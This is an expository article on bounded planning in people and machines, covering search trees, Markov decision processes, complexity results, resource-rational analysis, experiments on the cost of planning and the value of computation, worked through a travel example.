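# Bounded planning and the cost of thinking ahead

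## Why complete planning is out of reach

Planning means using a model of the world to work out the consequences of possible actions before choosing one. People plan routes and careers, chess programs plan moves, and delivery robots plan paths. Repeating what worked before is quick, but it gives no guidance in new situations. Planning does, but it takes time and effort, and the number of possible futures grows so fast with each further step that an agent can examine all of them only in small problems. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists therefore study bounded planning, which is about how agents with limited time and computing power plan and how they should.

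### A trip with several stages

Suppose a traveller has four days to cross a country and each morning has three new towns within reach. The traveller's *world model* is an internal account of what each action would lead to, such as that the coast bus takes five hours or that the hill town fills up in August. If that account is wrong, even careful reasoning from it can lead to a bad plan.

The *decision tree* is the branching set of routes the traveller could consider, together with the situations along them. Its root is the present situation. Three branches lead from the root to the towns within reach, three more lead on from each of those towns, and so on to the fourth day. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues) describes search through such a tree as the dominant framework for modelling how people plan. Chess and Go programs also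 search trees of this kind.

*Planning depth* is the number of steps ahead that a planner looks, here counted in days. *Breadth* is the number of alternatives the planner considers at each step. The basic unit of planning is a *node expansion*, in which the planner examines one possible situation and adds the situations that could follow it to the tree. A traveller who considers all three towns for each of the next two days plans at a depth of two days and a breadth of three. This takes four node expansions, one for the present situation and one for each town the traveller could reach tomorrow, and produces nine two-day routes.

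Two days of the trip remain unexamined, though, and the nine routes end in different places. To choose among them, the traveller needs a *heuristic evaluation*, a quick estimate of how good a situation is that replaces further search. The traveller could use the number of kilometres left to the destination. The usual example from chess is a count of the pieces, with more points for a rook than for a pawn. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of human play that evaluates positions with a weighted count of patterns on the board.

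Depth and breadth can vary across the tree. The traveller may follow the coastal branch to its end and drop the mountain branch after one look. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) also uses a road trip as an example. In its example, the driver wants a strategy for deciding which destinations and stops to look into next, based on what the driver already knows, and when to stop planning.

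### How fast the possibilities multiply

With K options at each of N steps, there are K^N possible sequences. The four-day trip has 3^4 = 81 routes, and the traveller could draw the whole tree on a large sheet of paper with 40 node expansions. A two-week trip with five towns within reach each morning has 5^14 routes, or about 6.1 billion. Considering one route per second, without sleep, would take about 193 years.

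Faster thinking helps little when the number of routes grows this quickly. Each extra day multiplies the routes by five, so a machine a million times as fast as the traveller could plan a trip only eight or nine days longer in the same time. Chance also increases the number of possibilities. If every bus on the four-day trip may or may not run, each choice has two possible outcomes, and the 81 routes become 6^4 = 1,296 possible histories. A complete plan then has to include what to do after each cancellation.

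Not all of this work is necessary, because many routes pass through the same place. The standard way to use that fact is to describe the problem as a *Markov decision process*. It has four main parts: the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for taking an action in a state. Many versions, including the one Skirzyński and colleagues define, add a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The solution is a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every state.

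Under that assumption the traveller can work backwards. On the last morning the best choice from each town is easy to find. On the morning before, the value of going to a town is the reward for going there plus the value, already worked out, of being there with one day left. Richard Bellman put this into an equation in the 1950s:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and γ is the discount factor. The sum runs over the states s′ that might come next, each weighted by its probability. In a country of 20 towns, there are 280 combinations of town and day over two weeks of travel. With five options at each, the traveller compares 1,400 possibilities instead of 6.1 billion.

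The saving lasts only while the list of states stays short, and a state must contain everything that matters for what follows. If travellers dislike visiting a town twice, the state has to record which towns they have already visited. With twenty towns, there are 2^20 combinations of visited and unvisited towns, and adding the current town and the day makes up to 294 million states. Games have the same problem. Four-in-a-row, an enlarged form of noughts and crosses on a board of four rows by nine columns, has rules that take a minute to learn. Yet van Opheusden and colleagues put the number of positions in unfinished games at about 1.2 × 10^16, counting each position only once however many sequences of moves lead to it. At one position a second, a player would need some 380 million years to look at them all.

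### What complexity theory adds

Complexity theorists study how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. They call an algorithm *polynomial* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. If an algorithm takes n^3 steps on an input of size n, doubling n multiplies the work by eight, whereas if it takes 2^n steps, adding just one to n doubles the work.

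Markov decision processes can be solved in polynomial time if the planner knows all the probabilities and rewards and can list them in a table. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013), a survey first presented in 1995, explains that such a problem can be written as a linear program, a search for the largest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints, and that polynomial algorithms exist for linear programs. The survey also covers a result that Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis published in 1987. If these processes could be solved very fast by splitting the work among many processors, so could every problem with a polynomial algorithm, which researchers think unlikely. The work does split well when each action has only one possible outcome.

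One question from that survey now has an answer. Littman and colleagues knew of no algorithm for general Markov decision processes whose number of arithmetic steps depended only on the number of states and actions, and not on how many digits the probabilities and rewards had. They noted that such an algorithm for linear programs would also provide one for these processes. OpenAI published one for linear programs in November 2026, and Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts it as solving one of the two big open problems in optimisation. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also lists a polynomial algorithm for two-player zero-sum games that involve chance and in which both players see the whole position. Neither result reduces the number of positions in four-in-a-row. The bounds are polynomial in the number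 of states, and with 10^16 states even one step per state is a great deal of computation.

Planning is harder when the planner cannot see which state it is in. The traveller, for example, may not learn whether the ferry is running until they reach the harbour. In a *partly observed* Markov decision process, the planner has to reason from probabilities over states and prepare for each observation that might arrive. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in the same 1987 paper that finding the best plan for such a process is *PSPACE-complete*, even for a limited number of steps. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is complete for the class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it efficiently, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving them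 all. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can solve every case.

*Classical planning* involves no chance and no hidden facts, but Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that just deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is also PSPACE-complete. The difficulty comes from how compactly planners describe these problems. They define each action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes, rather than listing every state. For example, boarding the ferry requires having a ticket and being at the harbour, and it puts the traveller on the island. Fifty yes-or-no facts fit on a page but define 2^50 states, about 10^15.

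A polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem would also show that P equals NP, meaning that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that he believes P and NP differ but sees no good approach to a proof.

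Results like these concern the hardest instances of a whole class of problems, so they don't show that every planning problem is hard. Theorists prove them by showing that planning problems can encode every other problem in PSPACE, and few holiday plans resemble those encodings. The four-day trip is an instance of classical planning, but it has only 81 routes. Even long plans can be simple. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs requires more than a million moves, yet a short rule gives every one of them.

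The same gap between worst case and practice appears in everyday solvers. According to *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022), people usually solve Markov decision processes with policy iteration, which evaluates the current policy, improves it wherever a better action is available, and repeats. John Fearnley proved in 2010 that, for some ways of adding up rewards, this method can take exponentially many rounds. People still use it because the problems they need to solve differ from those in the proof. The second of OpenAI's November results rules out a polynomial running time for the textbook version of the simplex method, the classic procedure for linear programs. Huiberts says the result has limited practical relevance, partly because the smallest counterexample has 10^(10^19) dimensions and partly because real implementations differ from the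 textbook version.

A better worst-case bound may also make no difference in practice. In October 2026 researchers refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for a basic problem of logic takes exponential time in the worst case. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow nonetheless predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the solvers already in use. The theorems rule out one fast method for every problem, but whether complete planning is out of reach for a particular agent depends on how many states its problem has, how much structure the agent can exploit, and how much time it has.

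### From "good enough" to resource rationality

An agent that cannot examine every option needs a principle other than "choose the best". Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, proposed one in the 1950s that he called *satisficing*. The chooser sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that meets it. The level can rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. Simon offered satisficing as a description of what people and firms can manage, and it does not specify what level the chooser ought to set.

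A second answer to that question is to treat the effort of choosing as part of the choice. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces this idea to 1968, when J. E. Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed that a decision-maker could select steps of reasoning by how much they were expected to improve the decision. Good had chess in mind. He later used the phrase "Type II rationality" for agents that solve this selection problem optimally before they act. The problem, now called the *metalevel problem*, is to decide what to think about next and when to stop thinking and act. A *computation* is any internal step of thought that uses time or other resources and may change the decision, such as a node expansion. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald formalized the metalevel problem around 1990 and used it to guide a program that played the board game Othello.

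Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths brought the idea into psychology as *resource-rational analysis*. An agent is resource-rational if it makes the best trade-off between the quality of its decisions and the cost of the thinking behind them. Researchers start from the mental operations available to people and the cost of each, derive the best strategy, and compare it with people's behaviour. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues apply this method to planning in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*. Their optimal strategy maximises the expected utility of carrying out the plan, minus the total cost of the operations used to make it.

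Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, write the objective in its plainest form:

RR(h, e) = E[R_total | h, e] − λ · E[N | h, e]

Here h is a planning strategy and e is the environment in which the agent uses it. R_total is the total reward from carrying out the resulting plan, N is the number of planning operations the strategy performs, and E[…] is the average over the problems the agent may face in that environment. The factor λ (lambda) converts operations into units of reward. If λ is 2, an operation has to improve the outcome by at least two points on average to be worthwhile.

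The formula scores planning strategies rather than individual plans. A traveller who chooses hastily and happens on the perfect route still has a poor strategy if hasty choices usually lead to worse routes. A resource-rational agent doesn't have to work out the best strategy for itself, since habit, teaching or evolution may have supplied it. Skirzyński and colleagues limit their definition to strategies the agent can carry out. Whether an agent could solve the metalevel problem with a reasonable amount of computation is a separate difficulty, as is how to measure the resources that planning uses. Hay and colleagues call a fixed cost per computation a simplification, and Skirzyński and colleagues use a more general term for the time and mental resources a strategy requires.

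### Three standards for a plan

"The traveller planned well" can mean three things. It can mean that the traveller found the best possible plan, however much effort it took. It can mean that they found the best plan possible within a fixed budget of time or operations, with no penalty for thinking within that budget. Or it can mean that they did best after we subtract a penalty of λ for every planning operation.

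Suppose the 81 routes have values spread evenly and independently between 0 and 100 points, and the traveller learns a route's value by checking it but loses one point for each route checked. (Real routes share legs, so their values would not be independent, but assuming independence simplifies the arithmetic.) The best of n checked routes then has an average value of 100 × n/(n + 1) points.

| Standard or rule | Routes checked | Average value of the chosen route | Average value net of checking |
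|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan, whatever the effort | 81 | 98.8 | 17.8 |
| Best plan within a budget of 20 checks | 20 | 95.2 | 75.2 |
| Best net of cost, number of checks fixed in advance | 9 | 90.0 | 81.0 |
| Best net of cost, free to stop at any point | about 7 on average | 92.9 | 85.9 |

Insisting on the best route improves the traveller's route by less than nine points compared with checking nine routes, but the extra checks take away 72 points. In the last row, the traveller may stop at any point. The best rule is then to take the first route worth at least 85.9 points, because above that level another check gains, on average, less than the one point deducted for making it. This is satisficing in Simon's sense, except that the aspiration level is now derived from the deduction for each check.

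The standards can also be combined. Hay and colleagues note that a deadline or budget can be added to a penalty per computation, as for a chess player who dislikes long thought and also has a clock. How much planning is rational under the net standard depends heavily on λ. If λ is a hundredth of a point per check, a traveller who must decide in advance how many routes to check should check all 81, so complete planning is rational. If λ is above 12.5 points per check, the traveller should pick a route without checking any.

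## What thinking ahead costs

In the last example, the traveller lost one point for each route checked. That point could stand for time, the strain of concentrating, or something else. Researchers use "the cost of planning" for at least four different things, and an agent can face one of them without the others.

### Four things called cost

The most obvious cost of thinking ahead is time. While the traveller compares routes, buses leave. Economists call the value of the best alternative given up an *opportunity cost*. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes a model by Mehdi Keramati and colleagues in which the cost of planning is the reward a person could have collected by acting from habit in the same time.

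Mental effort is the feeling that thinking is hard work. It depends on more than time, since an hour of reading a bus timetable tires people more than an hour of looking out of the window.

Working memory holds a small amount of information in mind while a person uses it. Its limits affect both how much people can plan and which methods they can use. A traveller can check all 81 routes one after another by remembering only the best so far, but nobody can compare all 81 at once without writing them down.

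Information-processing cost is a mathematical measure, usually in bits, of how far a plan departs from what the agent would have done without planning. It is not a feeling of effort, and it can be calculated without timing the agent.

Errors also accumulate over a long plan, which makes the plan less useful but doesn't change how much effort it takes to make.

### A price or a limit

Some costs of thinking ahead rise with the amount of thought but never prevent more of it. Others set a hard limit on how much thought is possible. The two can look the same until the stakes change, because higher stakes can justify more thought in the first case but can't raise the limit in the second.

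The traveller who loses one point per check and has to fix the number of checks in advance does best with nine. If every route becomes worth five times as much, the best number rises to 21, and if every route becomes worth a quarter as much, it falls to four. A traveller who loses no points for checking but can check at most nine routes checks nine in all three cases.

A limit can also force a trade-off. If someone has a fixed amount of attention for the morning, each minute spent on the route leaves less for everything else, just as thinking for a long time about one move in a timed chess game leaves less time for later moves. Kuperwajs and colleagues list as an open question how best to search a decision tree when the constraint is limited memory rather than a fixed penalty for each computation.

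### Planning measured in bits

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, start with the example of someone packing at home three hours before a flight. This person plans to finish packing and take a car to the airport, but leaves planning the walk from security to the gate for later. The plan is detailed where detail helps with the next action and vague elsewhere, and their theory specifies how vague it should be.

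It distinguishes the state s that the agent is in, such as the bedroom, from the states s̃ that the agent imagines, such as the security hall. For each imagined state the agent sets a level of attention, β. The probability of each action a in the plan is then

π̃(a | s̃; s) ∝ exp[ β(s̃; s) × Q̃(s̃, a; s) ]

where Q̃ is the value of the action if the agent goes on to follow the same plan. When β is zero, every action is equally likely, so the agent has planned nothing for that state. As β grows, the plan settles on the best action.

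The cost of a plan is its distance from a default, which Ho and colleagues take to be choosing at random. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p stands for the plan's probabilities and q for the default's, and add it up over all the imagined states. Logarithms to base 2 give the cost in bits. If the traveller has three towns within reach, the cost is 0 bits for leaving the choice open, 0.58 bits for ruling out one town and staying undecided between the other two, and 1.58 bits for settling on a single town.

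The last step puts reward and cost into a version of Bellman's equation:

V(s) = max over β of { Σ π̃(a | s; s) Q(s, a) − λC }

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

C is the total cost of the plan, and λ is now the cost per unit of information rather than per planning operation. The agent chooses where to direct its attention, instead of choosing an action as in Bellman's original equation, and the resulting plan gives the probabilities for its next action. As in the original, V depends on the values of later states, but these values now subtract the cost of the planning the agent will do there. An agent in the bedroom can therefore leave the route to the gate vague without ignoring it, since the equation allows for working it out at the airport and includes the cost of doing so.

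Ho and colleagues solved the equation for a grid of four rooms with doorways between them and a goal in one corner. The best plans were precise at the doorways on the way to the goal and at squares near the agent, and vague elsewhere.

One weakness of this measure is that it covers the finished plan but not the search for it. A chess player may see a recapture at once but need half an hour to find a quiet winning move. If both positions have the same number of legal moves, settling on either move takes the same number of bits. Ho and colleagues see an advantage in the measure not depending on how a particular agent represents the task, but for the same reason it may be a poor guide to how long thinking takes.

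Ho and colleagues still tested it against thinking time, assuming that a plan with a higher cost takes longer to form. In their first experiment, 50 people each moved a circle through 50 mazes on a 9-by-9 grid, and the researchers measured how long each person took to make the first move after a maze appeared. The predicted planning cost was the strongest of eight predictors, ahead of the length of the shortest path, the number of turns and the number of squares that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to explore. On its own, it explained only 12 per cent of the differences between mazes in average reaction time (on a logarithmic scale), while the A* count explained 0.3 per cent.

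Ho and colleagues used a second experiment to look for the vague parts of people's plans. Sixty people played 64 rounds, and in half of them the circle vanished for three quarters of a second and reappeared at a random spot in the maze. Someone who has already planned for that spot should move on quickly. People took longer when the theory's best plan after the jump differed more from its best plan before, while measures based on path length and A* search did not predict how long they took. But longer jumps may slow people simply because they are more disorienting. When the researchers added the length of the jump to the analysis, it became the strongest predictor, and the test statistic for the difference between plans fell from 24.7 to 4.8. The difference between plans was still a statistically significant predictor, but much less of the delay was left for partial planning to explain.

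### Looking further or replanning more often

Time pressure is a more direct way to make planning harder. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (Snider, Lee and colleagues, 2015), a triangular lattice of disks scrolled down a touchscreen. Players traced a path upwards, at each step touching one of the two disks just above the last. Bigger disks earned more points, from 1 to 81. In one of the paper's examples, a player who looks one row ahead takes a disk worth 64 over one worth 16, but can then get at most 16 more, for a total of 80. A player who looks two rows ahead starts with the 16 because it leads to an 81, for a total of 97.

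Snider and colleagues compared six human players with simulated ones. Each simulated player looked d rows ahead, compared every path to that depth, and followed the best one for r steps before planning again. A player that follows each plan for longer does less work but ignores the rows that have come within range since it made the plan. The table shows which simulated players matched the human scores.

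| Scrolling speed | Depth when replanning at every step | Depth when replanning less often |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (63 mm per second) | 4 rows | 5 rows, replanning every 3 to 5 steps |
| Fast (189 mm per second) | 2 rows | 3 rows, replanning only when the plan runs out |

Adding up every path separately takes about 2^d × (d + 1)/r operations per step for someone who plans d rows ahead and replans every r steps. At the fast speed, this comes to 12 operations for planning two rows ahead with constant replanning, and about 11 for planning three rows ahead with less frequent replanning. Snider and colleagues conclude that people have a fixed amount of computation available and plan an extra row ahead by keeping an older plan.

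The evidence for that trade-off is weaker than it looks. Each pair in the table consists of two simulated strategies that would have earned the same score, and nobody observed a player switching between them. Replanning less often lowers a simulated score and looking further ahead raises it, so such pairs would turn up even for a player who never changed strategy. When Snider and colleagues matched the simulations to individual choices instead of total scores, replanning at every step fitted best through the middle of the lattice.

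The evidence for the effect of speed is stronger. Three ways of estimating planning depth all gave a greater depth at the slow speed, although the estimates for that speed ranged from 3.3 to 5 rows. Even under pressure, the players took nearly all disk sizes into account, although they could have saved work by chasing only the biggest disks. There were six players, two of them from the research team, so it's hard to know how widely these results hold.

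Snider and colleagues varied the time available and the penalty for missing a disk, but not how much a good path was worth. Their experiment therefore does not show whether people can plan only a fixed amount at each step, or could plan more but weigh the effort against the benefit.

### Do people plan more when more is at stake?

In the *demand selection task*, which Wouter Kool and others introduced in 2010, people choose between options that require different amounts of concentration. They develop a strong preference for the easier option, and saving time or avoiding errors doesn't fully explain it. Later research also varied the rewards, and found that people become less willing to do a task as it gets more demanding, but that enough money makes up for this. People in these studies seem to weigh effort against reward, though the tasks involve little planning.

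The standard test for planning is the *two-step task*, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. In a popular version, the player chooses between two spaceships. One flies to the red planet 70 per cent of the time and to the purple planet otherwise, and the other does the reverse. On each planet the player chooses between two aliens, each of which gives treasure with a probability that drifts slowly between 25 and 75 per cent.

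Suppose the player takes the ship that usually goes to the red planet, but this time it lands on the purple one and the player finds treasure. A player acting from habit will choose the same ship again because it led to treasure, while one who plans will switch ships because the other is more likely to reach the purple planet. Researchers call the habitual strategy *model-free* and the planning strategy *model-based*. They fit a weight to each person's choices, from 0 for pure habit to 1 for pure planning, and most people fall somewhere in between.

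When Ross Otto and colleagues made people hold two numbers in mind during some trials, planning nearly disappeared on those trials. People may have weighed the effort of planning against its benefit, or they may simply plan whenever their working memory is free. Raising the stakes should distinguish these explanations, provided that planning increases the reward people earn.

In the original task it hardly does. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated players with every mixture of habit and planning and found that the planners earned no more than the rest. They traced this to five features:

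- The aliens' chances of paying out are close together, about a sixth apart on average, so finding the better one gains little.
- The chances drift so slowly that habit keeps up with them.
- Rare flights take a planner to the wrong planet.
- With two aliens on each planet, both planets usually have a decent one.
- A single win or loss reveals little about an alien's chances.

Removing one feature of the original task made little difference, but removing all five made the link between planning and reward about 230 times as strong. In the new version, each ship always reaches the same planet, and each planet has one alien that gives a varying number of points. Each trial starts with one of two pairs of ships, and both pairs serve the same two planets. After a high reward, a player who plans can use what they learned with either pair, while a player relying on habit applies it only to the ship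 that led there. The planning weight correlated with earnings at 0.55 among 184 people who played this version, compared with 0.10 among 197 who played the original. According to the fitted line, going from pure habit to pure planning would raise earnings in the new version from 0.58 to 1.25 points per trial.

In both versions, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, multiplied the rewards by five on some trials and told players so at the start of each one. In the new version, people planned more when the stakes were high. The median planning weight rose from 0.65 to 0.87 in one analysis from the paper's supplement. In the original version, the weight did not change reliably. Players of the original had noticed the stakes, because their choices became less random at high stakes, but they did not plan more where planning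 did not increase their rewards. Neither a hard limit on planning that was already binding at low stakes nor a simple rule of trying harder for more money can explain this pattern.

Later work has replicated the stakes effect. *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol* reports it among 126 people, with a Bayes factor of about seven million, meaning the data were that many times more likely if the effect existed than if it did not. Players planned less when the flights kept changing and they had to relearn them, but higher stakes still increased planning. Higher stakes don't improve every kind of control, however. *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases* examines people's tendency to act when they could win a reward and hold back when they could lose something. Raising the stakes fivefold slowed their responses but did not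 help them resist this tendency.

The cost of planning is harder to manipulate cleanly than the benefit, because a more complex plan may be too difficult for people as well as discouraging. In *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2018) had people choose between space stations before choosing a ship on some trials. With this extra choice, the average planning weight at the start of a trial fell from 0.70 to 0.50. To test whether people had simply been unable to work out the longer plan, the researchers repeated the experiment with more training and ten seconds per choice instead of two. They also included occasional trials on which one planet held a diamond worth 200 points, compared with at most nine points on an ordinary trial. Even the 54 people who chose the correct route to every diamond planned less on ordinary trials with the extra choice.

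This suggests that they could plan but often chose not to. However, the diamond trials are an easier test, because finding the way to one known planet takes less memory than comparing three planets whose payoffs keep changing. Some of the drop may therefore still reflect a limit on their ability to plan.

By contrast, *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* reports that people tended to plan more as the task became more complex, and fell back on habit only when they were also very uncertain about where their actions would lead. The results may be compatible, since complexity can increase both the benefit of planning and the effort it requires, and whether people plan more then depends on which grows faster.

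### What the two-step task measures

All the conclusions about stakes depend on interpreting the fitted weight as the amount of planning. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe two challenges to this interpretation. Some researchers argue that more sophisticated forms of habit learning can produce choices that look like planning. Others argue that people who seem to act from habit may be planning with a wrong idea of how the task works. For instance, a player who wrongly believes that a spaceship has changed its usual destination could plan carefully and still look habitual.

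*Hierarchical Action Control* raises the broader concern that people in multistage tasks may not divide the task into the states that the researchers' equations assume. Animals in the classic experiments on habit discovered the structure of their surroundings for themselves, while people in multistage tasks get instructions, and it is difficult to know what they have learned from those instructions.

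Planners earn more in the new version, but their planning is harder to detect. In the original, a single choice after a rare flight can indicate whether a player is relying on habit or planning. In the new version, habitual players and those who mix habit with planning make similar choices after a reward, so researchers depend on the fitted weight. When Kool and colleagues simulated 200 players whose true weights they knew, the fitted weights correlated with the true ones at 0.68. That is good enough to compare groups but imprecise for judging one person. The contrast between the two versions is still useful evidence, because any rival explanation of the stakes effect has to account for why higher stakes change the weight only in the version where planning earns more.

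### Is effort a resource or a signal?

People treat planning as a burden, but that doesn't explain what makes it one. One possible explanation is that hard thinking uses up or wears out something physical, and that people feel this as effort. The best argument for this is fatigue. Antonius Wiehler and colleagues reported in 2022 that glutamate, a chemical messenger, had built up in part of the prefrontal cortex after a day of demanding mental work, more than after a day of easy work. The people who had done the demanding work also came to prefer rewards that took less effort and less waiting. But the brain's total energy use rises very little during hard thought, and a bonus can improve a tired person's performance almost at once. The quick improvement would be surprising if the resource had run out, though people may hold some in reserve.

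Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the feeling of effort signals opportunity cost, the value of the next-best use of the same mental resources. The parts of the mind that planning relies on can do only a few things at once, so using them for one task means not using them for another. The strongest point in favour of this account is that the effort of a task seems to change with the alternatives to it. A tax form, for example, feels harder to finish with a phone on the desk. The account also explains why seeing feels effortless although it occupies a large part of the brain, since the visual system can be used for little else.

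The stakes experiments don't show which of these accounts is right, because people could weigh either a physical resource or a lost opportunity against the reward. The experiments with the extra space station are evidence against a simpler view, that the only drawback of planning is the time it takes. In the third of these experiments, choosing quickly didn't bring the reward any sooner, yet people still planned less when planning was more complex. This result is consistent with Kurzban's account, because people could have turned their attention to something else while they waited.

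A clearer test would be someone with nothing else to do, such as a traveller on an empty platform with no phone or book. Planning the rest of the trip there should feel almost effortless if effort reflects lost opportunities, but as hard as anywhere else if it reflects wear on the brain. Even this might not settle the matter. Kool and colleagues suggest that the brain may assign planning a fixed penalty, which saves working out the lost time and missed opportunities on each occasion. The traveller would then find planning tiring even though it used up nothing and there was nothing better to do.

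## What one more step of thought is worth

If every step of thought uses resources, the agent also has to estimate how much the step will help. A computation changes nothing in the outside world, so it is worth doing only if it might change what the agent does. The agent has to judge how likely that is before it knows the result.

Suppose a traveller has nearly settled on the coast route and is deciding whether to spend ten more minutes considering the mountain route. If nothing they could find out would make them switch, the ten minutes are wasted. If they have a one-in-five chance of finding a route worth 20 points more, the ten minutes gain them four points on average, minus the value of that time.

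### From pricing evidence to pricing thought

This calculation began as a way to price evidence. In Ronald Howard's information value theory of 1966, evidence is worth the expected value of the decision made with it, minus the expected value of the decision made without it. A company can use this to decide how much to pay for a market survey. Matheson extended the idea to analysis in 1968, asking how much more effort was worth spending on a bidding problem Howard had posed. Analysis brings in no outside facts, but the analyst doesn't know its result beforehand and can therefore treat it like the result of a survey.

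*Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) divides the value of computing into the expected value of the best action the agent can now take and the cost of the reasoning itself. The net value of a further computation is the rise in the action's expected value minus the added cost. Horvitz was working on decision systems for medicine, where delay is only one such cost. Another arises when a doctor uses a machine's recommendation without being able to follow the reasoning behind it.

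Russell and Wefald turned this accounting into a rule for choosing single steps of search. In the version in Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990), the program keeps taking the computation with the highest expected benefit minus cost until none has a positive net value, and then makes the move that looks best. For a computation about a rival to the current best move, the expected benefit is

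∫ p(x) (x − α) dx, taken over all x above α

where α is the value of the current best move and p(x) is the probability density of the rival's estimated value after the computation. Values below α don't count, because the program would then keep the move it already prefers. Computations about the current best move have a similar formula, and they help when they reveal that the move is worse than the runner-up. For some positions the program can skip the integral. If no change in a position's value could alter which move looks best, Russell calls the position irrelevant, and expanding it has no benefit at all.

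### Thinking as a decision process

Any such rule must specify how much of what later computations might add counts toward the benefit of the current one. Hay and colleagues made this question precise by writing the metalevel problem as a Markov decision process in which the agent moves between states of belief rather than places.

The rest of this section uses the example of a traveller choosing between two routes. The coast route is worth 0.5, and the traveller knows that. The mountain route is worth 1 if all its connections work and 0 if any fails. The traveller knows the timetables and the usual delays but has never worked out how often all the connections work, and regards every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. To learn more, they can simulate one trip on the mountain route in their head, with delays drawn as they might really occur. Each simulation reduces their payoff by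 c.

| Part of the process | In general | In the traveller's case |
|---|---|---|
| State | What the agent believes, given the results so far | The numbers of simulated successes (s) and failures (f) |
| Actions | Any available computation, or stopping | Simulate the mountain route again, or stop and leave |
| Transitions | The probability of each result, given the earlier ones | The next simulation succeeds with probability (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) |
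| Rewards | −c for each computation and, on stopping, the expected value of the best option | −c for each simulation and, on stopping, 0.5 or (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), whichever is larger |

The fraction (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) is the expected success rate after s successes and f failures, if all rates were equally likely to begin with. It is 1/2 before any simulation, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure.

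Let b be the agent's present belief and U(b) the expected value of the option that looks best under it. If the agent performs a computation e, its belief changes to some b′ that it cannot foresee. The value of being in belief b, for an agent that thinks optimally from then on, is

V(b) = max { U(b), max over e of [ −c + E V(b′) ] }

and the value of computation for e is

VOC(e, b) = −c + E V(b′) − U(b)

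The value of a computation e is how much better the agent expects to do by performing e and then continuing as well as possible than by acting now, after subtracting the cost of e and any later computations. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop computing and act.

When the agent stops thinking, its reward is the value it *expects* from the chosen option, although the traveller ends up with either 1 or 0. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) note in *Learning to select computations* that the expected and actual values are equal on average if the agent's model is unbiased. If the model is biased, they differ on average, and an agent that is too hopeful about mountain connections will misjudge both the value of the route and the value of thinking about those connections.

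### One step at a time

V(b′) is the awkward term, because it depends on everything the agent might go on to think. Russell and Wefald avoided it by judging each computation as if it were the last before acting. This one-step rule replaces V with U:

VOC₁(e, b) = −c + E U(b′) − U(b)

Before any simulation, both of the traveller's routes look worth 0.5. The first simulation succeeds half the time, which raises the expected value of the mountain route to 2/3, and the traveller takes it. The other half of the time it fails, and they take the coast route for 0.5. The average is 7/12, an improvement of 1/12. Taken by itself, the first simulation is worth running if c is below 1/12, or about 0.083.

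| Results so far | Expected value of the mountain route | Gain from exactly one more simulation, before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| One failure | 1/3 | 0 |
| One success | 2/3 | 0 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 1/20 |
| Two failures | 1/4 | 0 |

After one failure, the gain from one more simulation falls to zero. Even a success would only bring the mountain route back level with the coast, which wouldn't make the traveller better off. An agent following the one-step rule therefore stops there, even if each simulation deducts only a millionth of a point.

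Looking two simulations ahead gives a different answer, because two successes in a row would raise the estimate for the mountain route to 3/5, which is 0.1 better than the coast. The probability of this is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so the expected gain is 1/60. The traveller runs the second simulation only if the first succeeds, so this plan takes 4/3 simulations on average and is worthwhile if c is below 1/80. The same threshold applies after an initial success, when it would take two failures to send the traveller back to the coast.

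Hay and colleagues proved that an agent following the one-step rule may stop thinking too early but never continues when it should stop. The agent continues only if computing once and then acting is better than acting now. An optimal agent could follow that same plan, so acting now cannot be optimal. The agent may stop too early because changing its mind often takes more than one computation, and the rule considers only one.

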